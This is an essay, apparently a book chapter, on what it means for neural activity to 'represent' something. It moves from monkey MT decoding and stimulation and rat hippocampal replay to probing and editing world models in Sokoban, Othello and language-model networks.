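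Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein challenge this inference in *Decoding the Brain* (2019). They call it the decoder's dictum, the claim that being able to decode information from a pattern of activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They object that a decoder will use any difference that helps it sort the patterns, whether or not the brain can use it too. Researchers still disagree, for example, about whether decoders of tilt rely on the fine arrangement of cells that respond most to each tilt or on a coarser pattern spread across the visual cortex.

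A common answer is to restrict the decoder to weighted sums, because a neuron receiving signals from the area could compute one too. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein reply that this shows only that the brain could use the information. They recommend testing whether the decodable patterns also predict how well people do the task. In 2007 Mark Williams, Sabrina Dang and Nancy Kanwisher ran such a test with object shapes. They could decode shape from early visual areas and from a later area, the lateral occipital complex, but the patterns differed between people's correct and incorrect answers only in the later area.

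That is a real improvement, but a link between activity and correct answers is still a correlation, much like choice probability. LIP activity was strongly linked to correct answers even though LIP was not necessary for the task.

Decoding can still reveal whether an area contains certain information in a form that the decoder can exploit, as Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Pamela Douglas say in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (2019). An area can't use information it doesn't contain, so successful decoding leaves open the hypothesis that the area uses the information, which might have been ruled out. A failure to decode is harder to interpret. In a 2015 study of macaques, Julien Dubois, Archy de Berker and Doris Tsao could decode the identity of a face from single neurons but not from scans of the same region.

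The MT experiments suggest another defence of decoding, which is that it can provide hypotheses precise enough to test by intervention. Newsome and colleagues had to learn which direction the cells preferred before they could predict the effect of applying current to them. Researchers now work the same way with artificial networks.

### What neuroscientists mean by "represent"

The neuroscientist Romain Brette objects to an earlier step in the practice, the claim that a cell encodes a feature of the world. In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2019), he argues that such codes depend on details of the experiment that can't be read from the cell's firing. An MT cell's firing, for example, depends on the direction of the dots, but also on their speed, their position and how many move together. A moderate response could result from weak motion in the preferred direction or strong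 motion in a slightly different one. An experimenter can infer the direction from the firing only because she has fixed the other variables and knows their values.

Other MT cells respond differently to speed and position, so the monkey can resolve much of this ambiguity by drawing on the whole area. Brette's wider complaint is harder to answer. He holds that describing spikes as a code treats them as messages for a reader, when they are events that act on other cells at particular times. The stimulation experiments fit his description well, because we can report how a burst of spikes affects the monkey's decision without mentioning a code.

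Do neuroscientists mean more than this by "represent"? Luis Favela and Edouard Machery asked 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers about cases in which a brain responds to a stimulus. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023), they report that respondents were uncertain which cases involved representation and preferred to describe the brain's response in causal terms. Answers differed little between the three disciplines. Favela and Machery's *The concept of representation in the brain sciences* (2025) treats this uncertainty as a defect in the concept and discusses whether to reform or abandon it.

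The LIP papers illustrate the problem. Jeurissen and colleagues write that neurons in several areas "represent" the monkey's choice, then ask whether one of those areas has any causal role in it. They must therefore be using "represent" in a sense that doesn't require the neurons to help make the choice. A reader who takes the word in a philosopher's sense might think they had already established that the neurons' activity is used.

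Heemskerk is more optimistic because he looks at what researchers do instead of how they describe it. He argues that in some areas of neuroscience, such as face recognition, researchers choose their methods as if they were following a definite theory of content, even though nobody has written one down. He may be right about those areas. The survey is consistent with his view, since people can follow a rule they would struggle to state, but it suggests that we can't learn the rule by asking them.

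### Steering without a settled content

The monkeys in the original stimulation experiments had only two answers to choose from. A shift towards "right" might have meant that the dots seemed to move right, that they seemed to move less to the left, or just that the right-hand light seemed the better choice. In 1994 Daniel Salzman and Newsome gave monkeys eight directions to choose from. When the current and the dots signalled very different directions, the monkeys tended to choose one of the two rather than a direction in between. This fits the idea that the cells stand for a specific direction, and makes it much less likely that the current only biased the monkeys generally towards one side.

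But MT cells are also sensitive to depth. In 1998 Gregory DeAngelis, Bruce Cumming and Newsome showed that electrically stimulating MT could bias monkeys' judgements of depth. So the same kind of activity can influence judgements of direction in one task and of depth in another. We could say that it represents both, or that it represents motion at a certain depth and each task uses only part of that information. Both descriptions are compatible with all the effects of stimulation.

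The dots create an even simpler ambiguity, because none of them moved. Each one appeared briefly and vanished, and another appeared a short distance away. If MT activity represents that something out there is moving, it was false on every trial, including those on which the monkey was rewarded. If it represents a pattern of displacement in the image on the retina, it was usually true. The same disagreement arose over the frog and the pellet. Whichever content the activity has, the current would push the monkey's answer the same way, and silencing the cells would make the monkey equally bad at the task.

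## Hippocampal activity that departs from the animal's present position

The hippocampus is a part of the brain that mammals rely on for memory and navigation. Its activity usually follows the animal's position, but for brief moments it matches another place. This makes it harder to argue that the hippocampus only relays what reaches the senses. A sceptic could say that of MT cells, because they signalled motion while the dots were on the screen.

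### Reading a rat's position

In *The hippocampus as a spatial map*, O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971) reported recordings from 76 hippocampal cells in 23 rats. Eight of the cells fired only, or most, when the rat was in one part of a small platform and facing a particular way. The clearest of the eight fired only when an experimenter was also holding the rat lightly by the shoulders. On this limited evidence, they proposed that the hippocampus supplies the rest of the brain with a map. They also suggested that cells for one position, combined with a signal that the rat is moving, would activate the cells for the next position, so the map would anticipate what the rat was about to sense.

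Neuroscientists now call these place cells, and the area where a cell fires is its place field. By 1993 they could record from 73 to 148 hippocampal cells at once while a rat searched a box about 60 cm across for chocolate pellets. They calculated each cell's average firing rate at every spot, then guessed the rat's position by finding the spot whose averages best matched the rates during a single second. After they allowed 5 cm for errors in tracking the rat, the guesses were off by about 5 cm in two rats and 2 cm in a third. These figures slightly overstate the method's accuracy, because the averages came from the same stretch of recording as the test. When the experimenters removed a partition and let the rats into an unfamiliar half of the box, the guesses there were much less accurate at first, but improved within minutes as the rats explored.

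So far this is the same kind of dependence as in MT, with position in place of motion.

### Sequences that run ahead

When a rat pauses to eat or rest, its hippocampus produces sharp-wave ripples, short bursts of electrical oscillation at 150 to 250 cycles a second. During many of these bursts, place cells fire in the order the rat would cross their fields, but much faster. This is called replay, and it also happens in sleep.

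Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, asked whether such sequences are related to where a rat goes next. Four rats looked for liquid chocolate in a two-metre-square arena with 36 wells. The chocolate appeared alternately at randomly chosen wells and at a "home" well, which stayed the same all day and changed the next day. The rats took much shorter routes to the home well than to the random ones, so they evidently remembered it. No random well was repeated in the first 19 trials of each day, so every trip home during those trials began from a new place.

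Pfeiffer and Foster recorded up to 250 cells at once and decoded the bursts of activity that occurred while the rats stood still. Between 25% and 44% of the bursts traced a smooth path across the arena. The paths lasted about a tenth of a second on average and were between 40 cm and 2 metres long. To check that the decoder wasn't finding paths in noise, they shuffled the cells' identities in one control and the positions of the place fields in another. All 2,028 paths passed both tests.

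When a rat was away from home, the paths depicted by its hippocampal activity ended at the home well more often than anywhere else, and this preference moved when the well moved. The paths showed no such preference for places where the rats had spent longer, so time spent at the home well doesn't explain it. The paths also lay closer to the route the rat was about to take than to the one it had just taken, including during the first 19 trials. They matched the coming route better than they matched the direction of the rat's head, so head direction alone doesn't explain the match.

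During one of these bursts, a decoder that estimates the rat's present position gives the wrong answer. The activity no longer depends on where the rat is, but it still corresponds to places in an orderly way, and the rat might be using it to choose a route. Some bursts trace continuous routes to the food, which noise wouldn't produce. A theory that identifies content with the strongest dependence would still have to treat the bursts as noise, and only a small amount of it, because those that traced paths add up to less than 40 seconds in a session.

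### Does replay guide the next choice?

Researchers still dispute whether this activity represents upcoming events. In *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*, Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021) tested rats in an eight-arm maze where only one arm gave a large reward. A rat had to find that arm and keep returning to it. After the rat had collected 4 to 15 rewards there, the reward moved to another arm without warning. Before each choice the rat waited at a central port for 2 to 20 seconds, which gave it time to replay its options.

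Replaying an arm did not make the four rats more or less likely to visit it. They mostly replayed arms that had reliably held reward in the past, even after the reward had moved, and arms they hadn't visited lately. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that replay maintains memories. Loren Frank, the group's senior member, told the Simons Foundation (2021) that replay might still have some role in planning, though the group saw no effect on the next choice.

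Their maze separates the most reliable source of food from the rat's next destination. In Pfeiffer and Foster's arena, home was both, so a memory process that favours rewarding places would replay home even without any planning. The same doubt applies to an earlier result that *The content of hippocampal "replay"* reviews, in which replay before a choice tended to show the correct path. The rats chose correctly more than 85% of the time, so the correct path was also the one with the best record of reward.

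Reward history explains another of Pfeiffer and Foster's findings less well. On trials when a rat didn't head home, its replay still matched the route it was about to take, and home appeared in the replay less often. It may also matter that Gillespie's rats knew all eight arms well, while Pfeiffer and Foster's rats needed new routes.

More recent work supports both sides. *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* reports that sequences in the three seconds before an animal sets off distinguish its upcoming destinations. In *Long‐Term Memory Updating Parallels Altered Awake and Sleep Hippocampal Replays*, replay predicted rats' choices around the time a changed reward began to alter their preferences. In four rats whose preferences had not yet begun to change, it predicted neither their next choice nor their last. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven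 memory reactivation* presents a model that reproduces many features of replay using only principles of memory, but it allows that other parts of the brain might sometimes use replay to make decisions.

Replay may also help with later journeys. *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* proposes that replay builds a map around the home well, which the rat can then follow from anywhere. If so, we shouldn't expect a single replay to predict the rat's next turn.

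These studies mostly compare replay with behaviour, and a rat could choose its destination elsewhere in the brain and replay the route as a consequence. Pfeiffer and Foster cite experiments in which interrupting ripples in awake rats impaired their working memory. That shows the ripples are useful, but interrupting them removes all the replays they contain. To test whether the replay of a particular route matters, an experimenter would have to interrupt only those replays and see whether the rat avoided that route or got lost on it. The answer may also depend on the task, since *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals can take new routes to a fixed goal even when the hippocampus isn't working.

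### Moving the animal's place, and letting it move a place

Two experiments come closer to testing what place cells do. In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior* (2020), Robinson, Descamps and colleagues trained mice to run along a two-metre virtual track, stop in a reward zone and lick for sugar water. They identified the place cells in each mouse, then used light to activate a chosen group of them when the mouse reached the middle of the track. On average, about 14 of the targeted cells responded.

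Activating place cells whose fields lay in the reward zone made the mice lick more, as though they had already reached it. Activating cells with fields at the start of the track didn't increase licking, but it made the mice more likely to run past the reward than in the reward-zone sessions. Activating cells without place fields didn't increase licking either, even though more cells responded, so general excitement can't explain the effect.

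The increase in licking alone would be ambiguous, because cells active in the reward zone are active when mice lick. They might stand for the place, the expected sugar or the licking itself. The overshooting is more informative, because a mouse that thinks it is nearer the start has a reason to keep running. The light, like the current in MT, produced a false signal that the animal acted on.

Robinson and colleagues imposed that activity from outside, whereas Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface*, gave rats a reason to produce it themselves. The rats first ran on a treadmill to reach goals in a virtual arena, while the researchers trained a decoder to estimate the rats' position from their place cells. The researchers then disconnected the treadmill, so a rat could move through the arena only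 by producing activity that the decoder matched to another place. Three rats managed this, taking 15.1 seconds per goal compared with 6.9 when running, and a fourth failed. When Lai and colleagues shuffled the cells' spikes or the goals afterwards, the simulated trips took much longer, so the rats were neither changing their overall activity nor wandering at random through the map.

In the first task, the rat's view changed with the decoded position, so its cells might only have had to run slightly ahead of what it saw. A second task avoided that problem by keeping the rat at the centre of the arena while it moved a virtual object to the goal and held it there for several seconds. Performance didn't change when the researchers removed fast replay bursts from the data and reran the decoder, so the bursts weren't responsible for it.

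The rats could still see a tall marker at the goal and usually turned towards it, so the marker may have prompted the activity. *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback* describes rats that learned, for a reward, to produce the activity for a chosen distant location without any cue. Together these experiments are strong evidence that rats can deliberately call up a place. They don't show what the rat's brain normally does with such activity, because the experimenters' decoder turned it into movement or food.

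### When internal relations mirror external ones

Most of the theories so far ask what a single state is about. Many philosophers think that a map works differently, because the relations among its parts correspond to relations among the parts of something else. Let f pair each internal state with an external one. The two structures match when

a is related to b internally ⇔ f(a) is related to f(b) externally

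for the relations in question. A structural representation is an internal structure that matches its target in this way and that the system uses because it matches.

Suppose four rooms, north, east, south and west, form a ring, and a rat has a cell for each. Each cell excites the cells for the two neighbouring rooms. To get from north to south, the rat lets activity spread from the north cell and follows whichever chain reaches the south cell first. Now someone bricks up the door between east and south. The cells for those rooms still excite each other, so a rat that relies on this link may walk into a dead end. But every cell still fires in the right room, so neither a decoder nor any other measurement of how well each cell tracks its own room would find the error in the link.

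Robert Cummins explained error similarly in 1996. On his view, a structure represents whatever shares its form, and a system makes a mistake when it applies the structure to a target with a different form. The rat's mistake, on this view, is using an accurate map of yesterday's rooms for today's. Ramsey thinks structural representations, unlike relays, meet his job description challenge, because we explain the rat's success by saying that it consulted something that resembled the rooms.

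Shea uses place cells as a central example. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, but for Shea this relation counts only if the animal exploits it, for instance by using replay to pick a short route, so the argument over replay bears directly on his account. If the content of replay made no difference to anything the rat did, the pattern of activation would still match the layout of the places, but the rat would not exploit the match. If replay built maps for later use, the rat would exploit the match during learning and not at the moment of choice.

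Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski add in a 2017 paper that the match should make a causal difference. If we could swap more and more of the links in the four-room map, the rat should take more and more wrong turns. This experiment would be like Kolchinsky and Wolpert's scrambling, but applied to relations within the system.

### Is structure too cheap?

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman pointed out that matching structures are easy to find. For example, we can pair any five cups with any five stations on a railway line and call two cups "linked" if their stations are next to each other. The cups then match the railway, but only because we defined the relation to make them match. The usual reply is to count only relations that affect what happens inside the system. This excludes the links between cups, which have no effect on the cups, but includes excitation between place cells,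 because it affects which cell fires next.

This rules out invented relations, but a real relation may still match several things at once. A chain of cells that fire in order matches a row of places and the hours of a morning equally well. Robinson and colleagues note that the hippocampus also produces ordered sequences for dimensions other than space. Structure alone therefore can't determine what is represented, so a theory must appeal to the system's use of the structure or its history.

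Alex Morgan raised a different objection in 2014, that ordinary detectors also have structures that match what they detect. The heights of a thermometer's column have the same order as the temperatures that cause them, and the angles of a steam governor's arms have the same order as the engine's speeds. Danielle Nirshberg and Lawrence Shapiro concluded in 2021 that detectors and structural representations differ only in degree. Marco Facchin went further that year, arguing that detectors can meet all four of Gładziejewski's conditions for a structural representation: it resembles its target, guides action, can operate while detached from the target, and allows the system to detect errors. He concluded that if detectors fail Ramsey's challenge, structural representations fail it too.

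Defenders reply that a detector doesn't use the order of its states. The governor's linkage responds to the present angle and never goes from one angle to another to work something out. Critics can answer that the order matters even there, since the governor would fail if we rearranged which angle went with which speed. That is true, but the governor only needs the right response to each angle, which a list of separate rules could supply. Such a list wouldn't be enough for the rat with four rooms. It gets from the cell for the north room to the cell for the south room through a cell for a room it isn't in, and it can do so for pairs of rooms it has never travelled between. I think that is the difference, though systems could do more or less of this, so Nirshberg and Shapiro may well be right that there is no sharp line.

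### Detached from the present

That answer relies on detachment, which some philosophers treat as the mark of representation. John Haugeland argued in 1991 that a system needs representations when it must adjust its behaviour to things that aren't reliably present to it. In 1994 Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio called problems "representation-hungry" if they involve absent or merely possible things. This view is attractive because a state can't relay a signal from something that isn't sending one.

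As a definition of representation, though, the criterion is too strict. It implies that MT activity did not represent motion while the monkey was watching the dots, even though the experiments found that this activity served as evidence about them. If the criterion requires only detachment, it also admits too much, because one of Huygens's clocks would qualify once we carried it into another room, as would a plant's daily clock in the dark.

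Detachment from the animal's present position works better as evidence of representation than as a definition of it. When a rat's hippocampal cells fire in a sequence that matches a route to a distant well, we can rule out that they are signaling its present position, but we still have to find out whether the rat uses the route.

### Maps and plans in trained agents

Researchers looking for detached activity have far better access to artificial networks than to a rat's brain. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents to reach a given point in simulated houses. The agents had no vision or touch and received only the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading. They reached the goal 95% of the time in unfamiliar houses, along paths about 63% as efficient as the shortest route. An agent without memory almost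 never succeeded, and performance kept improving until the memory covered about a thousand steps.

The researchers could decode a detailed map of the open floor from this memory. Some of that information was available to any system that kept a record of its inputs, since the agent's inputs include its position at every step. The researchers learned more by copying the memory of an agent that had finished a journey into a second agent and setting it the same journey. The second agent did far better than without the transplant, even when it had to make the journey in reverse, and it skipped detours that the first had made. A stored list of moves wouldn't explain that. But the memories had also lost much of the information about detours, so some of the shortcuts may come from forgetting.

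Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no component for predicting the results of actions. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers.

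The researchers fitted probes to predict, from the network's activations at a single square, whether the agent would later push a box off that square and in which direction. Other probes did the same for the agent's own steps. Probes of the same kind did much worse when given the raw board. The predicted directions usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves, the probes predicted its later behaviour more accurately, evidently because the network was improving its route during the wait.

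To test whether the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short way and a long way to the solution. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short way, and the direction for the first step or push to a single square on the long way. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent then solved the long way, alongside the percentage when they added random directions of similar size instead.

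| Route altered | Direction added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | From probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | From probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random rows are a necessary comparison because, in most cases, a disturbance in a random direction also made the agent take the long route about a third of the time, though results varied widely between directions. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) studied networks that simulate Atari games and found that pushing their internal states further along probe directions changed the predictions more, with correlations above 0.95. The paper reports no comparison with random directions, and larger pushes in an irrelevant direction might have had the same effect.

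In the Sokoban experiment, the researchers supplied only the first arrow of the long route. In the examples they show, the network filled in the rest on squares they had not altered. This is hard to explain if each arrow is just a separate trigger for a move.

The probes estimate what the agent itself will do, so a decoded plan predicts the agent's actions partly because it causes them. A good plan must also fit the walls and boxes, and the agent's plans sometimes don't. Bush and colleagues show cases in which the agent starts on a route that a wall blocks, then replaces it with a longer one. They selected these cases as illustrations, and they leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in a less grid-like world.

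## A network trained on Othello moves

The Sokoban network received the whole board as input at every step. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network whose only input is a list of moves from the game Othello and whose only task is to predict a legal next move. They wanted to know whether it keeps track of the discs even though it never receives the board.

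### From a list of moves to a board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight grid, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour. The player then turns the trapped discs over. A list of moves therefore shows where each disc went, but not what colour it is now.

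Suppose letters name the rows and numbers name the columns. Black can open at C5, which turns the white disc at D5 black. A white reply at C6 turns D5 white again, but a reply at C4 leaves it black. D5 never appears in the list of moves, because its disc was on the board from the start, so its colour depends entirely on moves to other squares.

The network is a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. It has eight layers, and after each layer it holds 512 numbers for every move so far. Each of the 60 playable squares is a separate symbol, and nothing in the input indicates which squares are neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network made an illegal top prediction 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. A network trained on a much smaller set of championship games made illegal predictions 5.17%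 of the time.

A network might do this well by memorising games. Li, Hopkins and colleagues therefore trained another one without any game that opens at C5, which removes a quarter of the tree of possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then fitted probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe takes weighted sums of the network's numbers, while their nonlinear probe was a small neural network. The table gives each probe's error rate at the layer where it did best.

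| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Probes of the untrained network have a lower error rate because even random weights preserve some information about which squares the players have used. The large gap in the last column shows that training made the board much easier to decode.

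Training a network to predict doesn't always have this effect. Zahorodnii (2025), in *Improving World Models Using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, trained networks to predict a simulated bird's next distance readings as it flew between pipes. Some features of the scene were no easier to decode from the trained networks than from an untrained one, unless training also rewarded the networks for making other features, such as the bird's height, decodable.

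### Editing the board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues edited the decoded board to test whether the Othello network's predictions depend on it. They ran the network on an unfinished game, chose a square, and adjusted the network's numbers for the latest move until the probe decoded a different state for that square. A single edit wasn't enough, because the next layer still used the earlier moves and partly restored the square's original state. So they repeated the edit at each of the last five layers.

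For an edited board with N legal moves, the researchers took the network's N most probable moves and counted as errors the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position. Without the edit, its predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the edited board. Each illegal move takes the place of a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means that 0.12 errors per position amounts to about six illegal moves per hundred positions.

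They repeated the test on 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce. The network averaged 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it. This result is more impressive because the network can't have learned from examples which moves those boards allow.

These comparisons use an unedited network as the baseline, rather than one with its activations changed in a random direction. Random changes often altered the Sokoban agent's route, but that agent had only two main routes to choose from. A random change to the Othello network's activations would be very unlikely to produce exactly the moves that flipping one disc makes legal.

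### Why the choice of labels matters

Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the network stores the board in a nonlinear form, because the nonlinear probe did much better than the linear one. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe's error rate fell to 0.4%.

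To see why, let the owner of a disc be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let the turn be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. If +1 also stands for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

colour = owner × turn

Suppose that the network stores the owner and the turn. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of these, which cannot reproduce their product. The perceptron in the bucket experiment had the same difficulty detecting that exactly one of two motors was running. A nonlinear probe can multiply them. The nonlinearity was therefore in the step from the network's variables to the researchers' labels, and the probe performed that step.

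This also explains the linear probe's original score. About 53% of squares are empty, and a linear probe can identify them easily. If it guessed the colour of the disc on each of the remaining 47%, it would be wrong on half of them, or about 23.5% of all squares. That is close to the 20–25% error rates in the two studies.

The labels "mine" and "yours" suit the task because the network predicts moves for both players. With these labels, the network can use one rule for which moves are legal, whoever is about to play, whereas with "black" and "white" it would need two versions of the rule. Nanda and colleagues also found components that draw information only from alternate moves in the list, which separates one player's moves from the other's.

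Their simpler edit, which added the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the network's numbers, changed the predicted moves as accurately as the earlier method, with an average of 0.10 errors. Adding the direction for "empty", which should erase a disc, gave 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without the edit.

Their comparison with an untrained network is less useful. They report that its probes were right on only 34–37% of squares, which is worse than always guessing "empty". Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, gives a better baseline, which he calls a floor. He fitted decoders to a summary of the moves that recorded whether anyone had played on a square, who had done so and how long ago, but ignored every flip. This floor was about 80% accurate with either set of labels. He then calculated how much of the remaining accuracy a probe recovered:

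(probe's accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" was 98.6% accurate, which closed 92% of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy. A linear probe for black and white was only 74.5% accurate, which is below the floor. The black-and-white result therefore gives no evidence that the network keeps track of flips, although the same network's states contain an almost perfect record of them under the "mine" and "yours" labels.

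Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting our preconceptions onto a network. They imagine a neuron whose activity is the square of the distance between two objects. Its activity is a nonlinear code for distance but a linear one for squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravity. So when a researcher says that a network has no linear representation of something, the claim depends on her choice of variables as well as on the network.

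### Many local rules

A person could recover the board by replaying the game and updating the discs after each move. A game can have 60 moves, but the network has only eight layers, so it has to compute the board from many moves at once rather than one at a time.

Part of tracking the board is easy, because an occupied square never becomes empty again. Nanda and colleagues found that the first layer records which squares appear in the list of moves. Before that layer had finished, a probe could distinguish empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy.

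Disc colours are harder to compute. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe a neuron that follows a local rule. If the latest move was at A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is right when the disc at A4 has just trapped the discs at B4 and C4, but it can be wrong when the move trapped discs only in another direction. Other parts of the network then have to correct the error.

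Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. They tried to predict each neuron's activity from the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions about the board, such as whether a certain square was empty. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the layer they studied most closely.

The researchers then silenced neurons whose rules matched a particular pattern, such as a diagonal that makes a move to H3 legal. Away from the centre of the board, the move lost more than 90% of its probability in 34% of positions with that pattern, but in only 8% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons evidently contribute to the predictions that their rules describe. But the move kept at least a tenth of its probability in the other 66% of positions with the pattern, so other parts of the network must support the same predictions.

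The final moves of a game also show that the network doesn't depend on the board alone. From about the 30th move, Nanda and colleagues often found that the network had every legal move right in an earlier layer than their probe had the whole board right. Near the end, the probe sometimes never had the whole board right. They suggest that the network uses shortcuts because a larger share of the empty squares become legal moves as the board fills up. Yet editing the board after the 30th move still changed the predictions correctly, leaving 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without the edit.

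The decoded board is therefore one of several influences on the network's predictions. A correct prediction doesn't show that the board inside the network was correct, since a shortcut may have produced the same move. The existence of shortcuts also doesn't show that the board has no effect, just as the monkeys' success with LIP silenced didn't show that LIP normally has no effect.

The network may also keep track of some differences between boards better than others. If two boards differ by one disc but allow the same moves, confusing them would not harm the next prediction, though it might spoil a later one. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) notes that recent studies found the network's tracking of the board to be fragile in such cases. The paper attributes this to the part of training that improves the immediate prediction, which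 favours features that separate boards with different legal moves. It argues that the network still learns other features of the board because some help with later predictions and some share circuits with features that are useful now.

Other researchers have extended the work to different networks and games. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that they learned very similar features of the board, so the original result was not limited to one design. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes networks trained on a mixture of Othello variants, which require more than one set of rules. Linear decoders can also recover the pieces from the internal states of a chess network, according to *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), and editing those states shifts the network's moves predictably.

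A network's internal model of the board can be flawed even when its average accuracy is high. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a stricter test for chess networks, in which an adversary plays legal moves chosen to make the network play an illegal one. The adversary searches for positions where the network fails, which random games might rarely reach.

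### A definition of a world model

Three of the researchers behind the original Othello study later tried to define what such experiments have to show. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg start with a network that controls a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera observes a living room, and the network turns the images into commands for the motors. The room is the world, and a floor plan marked with the robot's position is a simplified version of it. The network contains a world model if

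g(internal state) = φ(world)

where φ turns the room into the marked floor plan and g is a probe that recovers the same thing from the network. Both functions must be simple. The researcher has to decide in advance what counts as simple, for example by allowing only linear probes. The equation need only hold approximately, since real networks make mistakes.

Without this restriction, almost any network that preserved its input would contain a model of everything that could be calculated from it. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, give a related reason for the restriction. Many different sets of hidden variables can fit the same data equally well, so a network counts as having recovered the true ones only if a simple transformation connects them to its internal states. The Othello network meets this requirement when the labels are "mine" and "yours".

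Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model "learned" if no equally simple function recovers it from the input. A linear function of the move list can show which squares are occupied, but not in general the discs' colours. Garg's floor is a tougher comparison because it includes nonlinear decoders and a helpful summary of the moves. Decoding accuracy for the "mine" and "yours" board is well above that floor.

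A world model is "emergent" if no equally simple function recovers it from the output. This rules out cases where the task requires the model. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), for example, presents a benchmark in which networks learn from ten million games to report the exact position, so finding the position inside one of them would not be surprising. The Othello network only has to produce legal moves. These partly reveal the board, since a legal move must be to an empty square, but different boards can allow the same moves. A researcher could test for emergence directly by trying to recover the board from the network's 60 output scores with a linear probe.

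Zhang and colleagues offer a possible explanation of why a network would form a model that its task doesn't require. They prove that, by one measure of complexity, going through the hidden variables never makes a single task simpler to solve, but does simplify solving enough suitable tasks that depend on the same variables. Othello resembles the case with many tasks, because the same board determines whether each of the 60 squares is a legal move.

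The last condition is that the model must be "causal", meaning that some feature of the output depends on it:

h(output) = φ₂(g(internal state))

Here h picks out a feature of the output, such as whether C4 is among the predicted moves, and φ₂ calculates that feature from the decoded board. If φ₂ can calculate the entire output, the model is causally complete.

Read literally, this equation could hold through correlation alone. In ordinary games, the network nearly always predicts legal moves, and the board determines which moves are legal, so the decoded board would match the predictions even if a separate part of the network produced them. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest testing the equation on internal states that ordinary inputs don't produce. The experiments with edited boards do this, especially those with impossible boards. They show that the Othello board is causal, but the shortcuts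 near the end of the game give reason to doubt that it is causally complete.

### Cities on a decoded map

Language models learn from text about the real world, which makes these conditions harder to apply. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave place names to the Llama-2 family of language models and fitted linear probes to estimate each place's coordinates from a model's internal state at the end of the name. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that a probe predicts. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

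Garg calculated how well decoders could do from spelling alone, using groups of two to four characters. A name ending in "-grad", for instance, is more likely to belong to a city in eastern Europe than in Brazil. The table compares his results with the published scores for the smallest and largest models, which have 7 billion and 70 billion weights.

| Places | Spelling alone | Smallest model | Largest model |
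|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

For the world and the United States, the probes recovered 63–77% of what spelling left unexplained. Many New York City names include a borough or a street number, and the largest model's score there is within the margin of error of the spelling score. The New York City scores are therefore not evidence that the probes recovered anything beyond spelling.

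Word statistics, like spelling, are a simple source of geographic information. In 2009 Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan estimated the latitudes and longitudes of American cities from statistics about which city names appear in similar contexts in newspapers. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg argue that if word statistics already contain a linear map, more work is needed to show that a language model has learned one.

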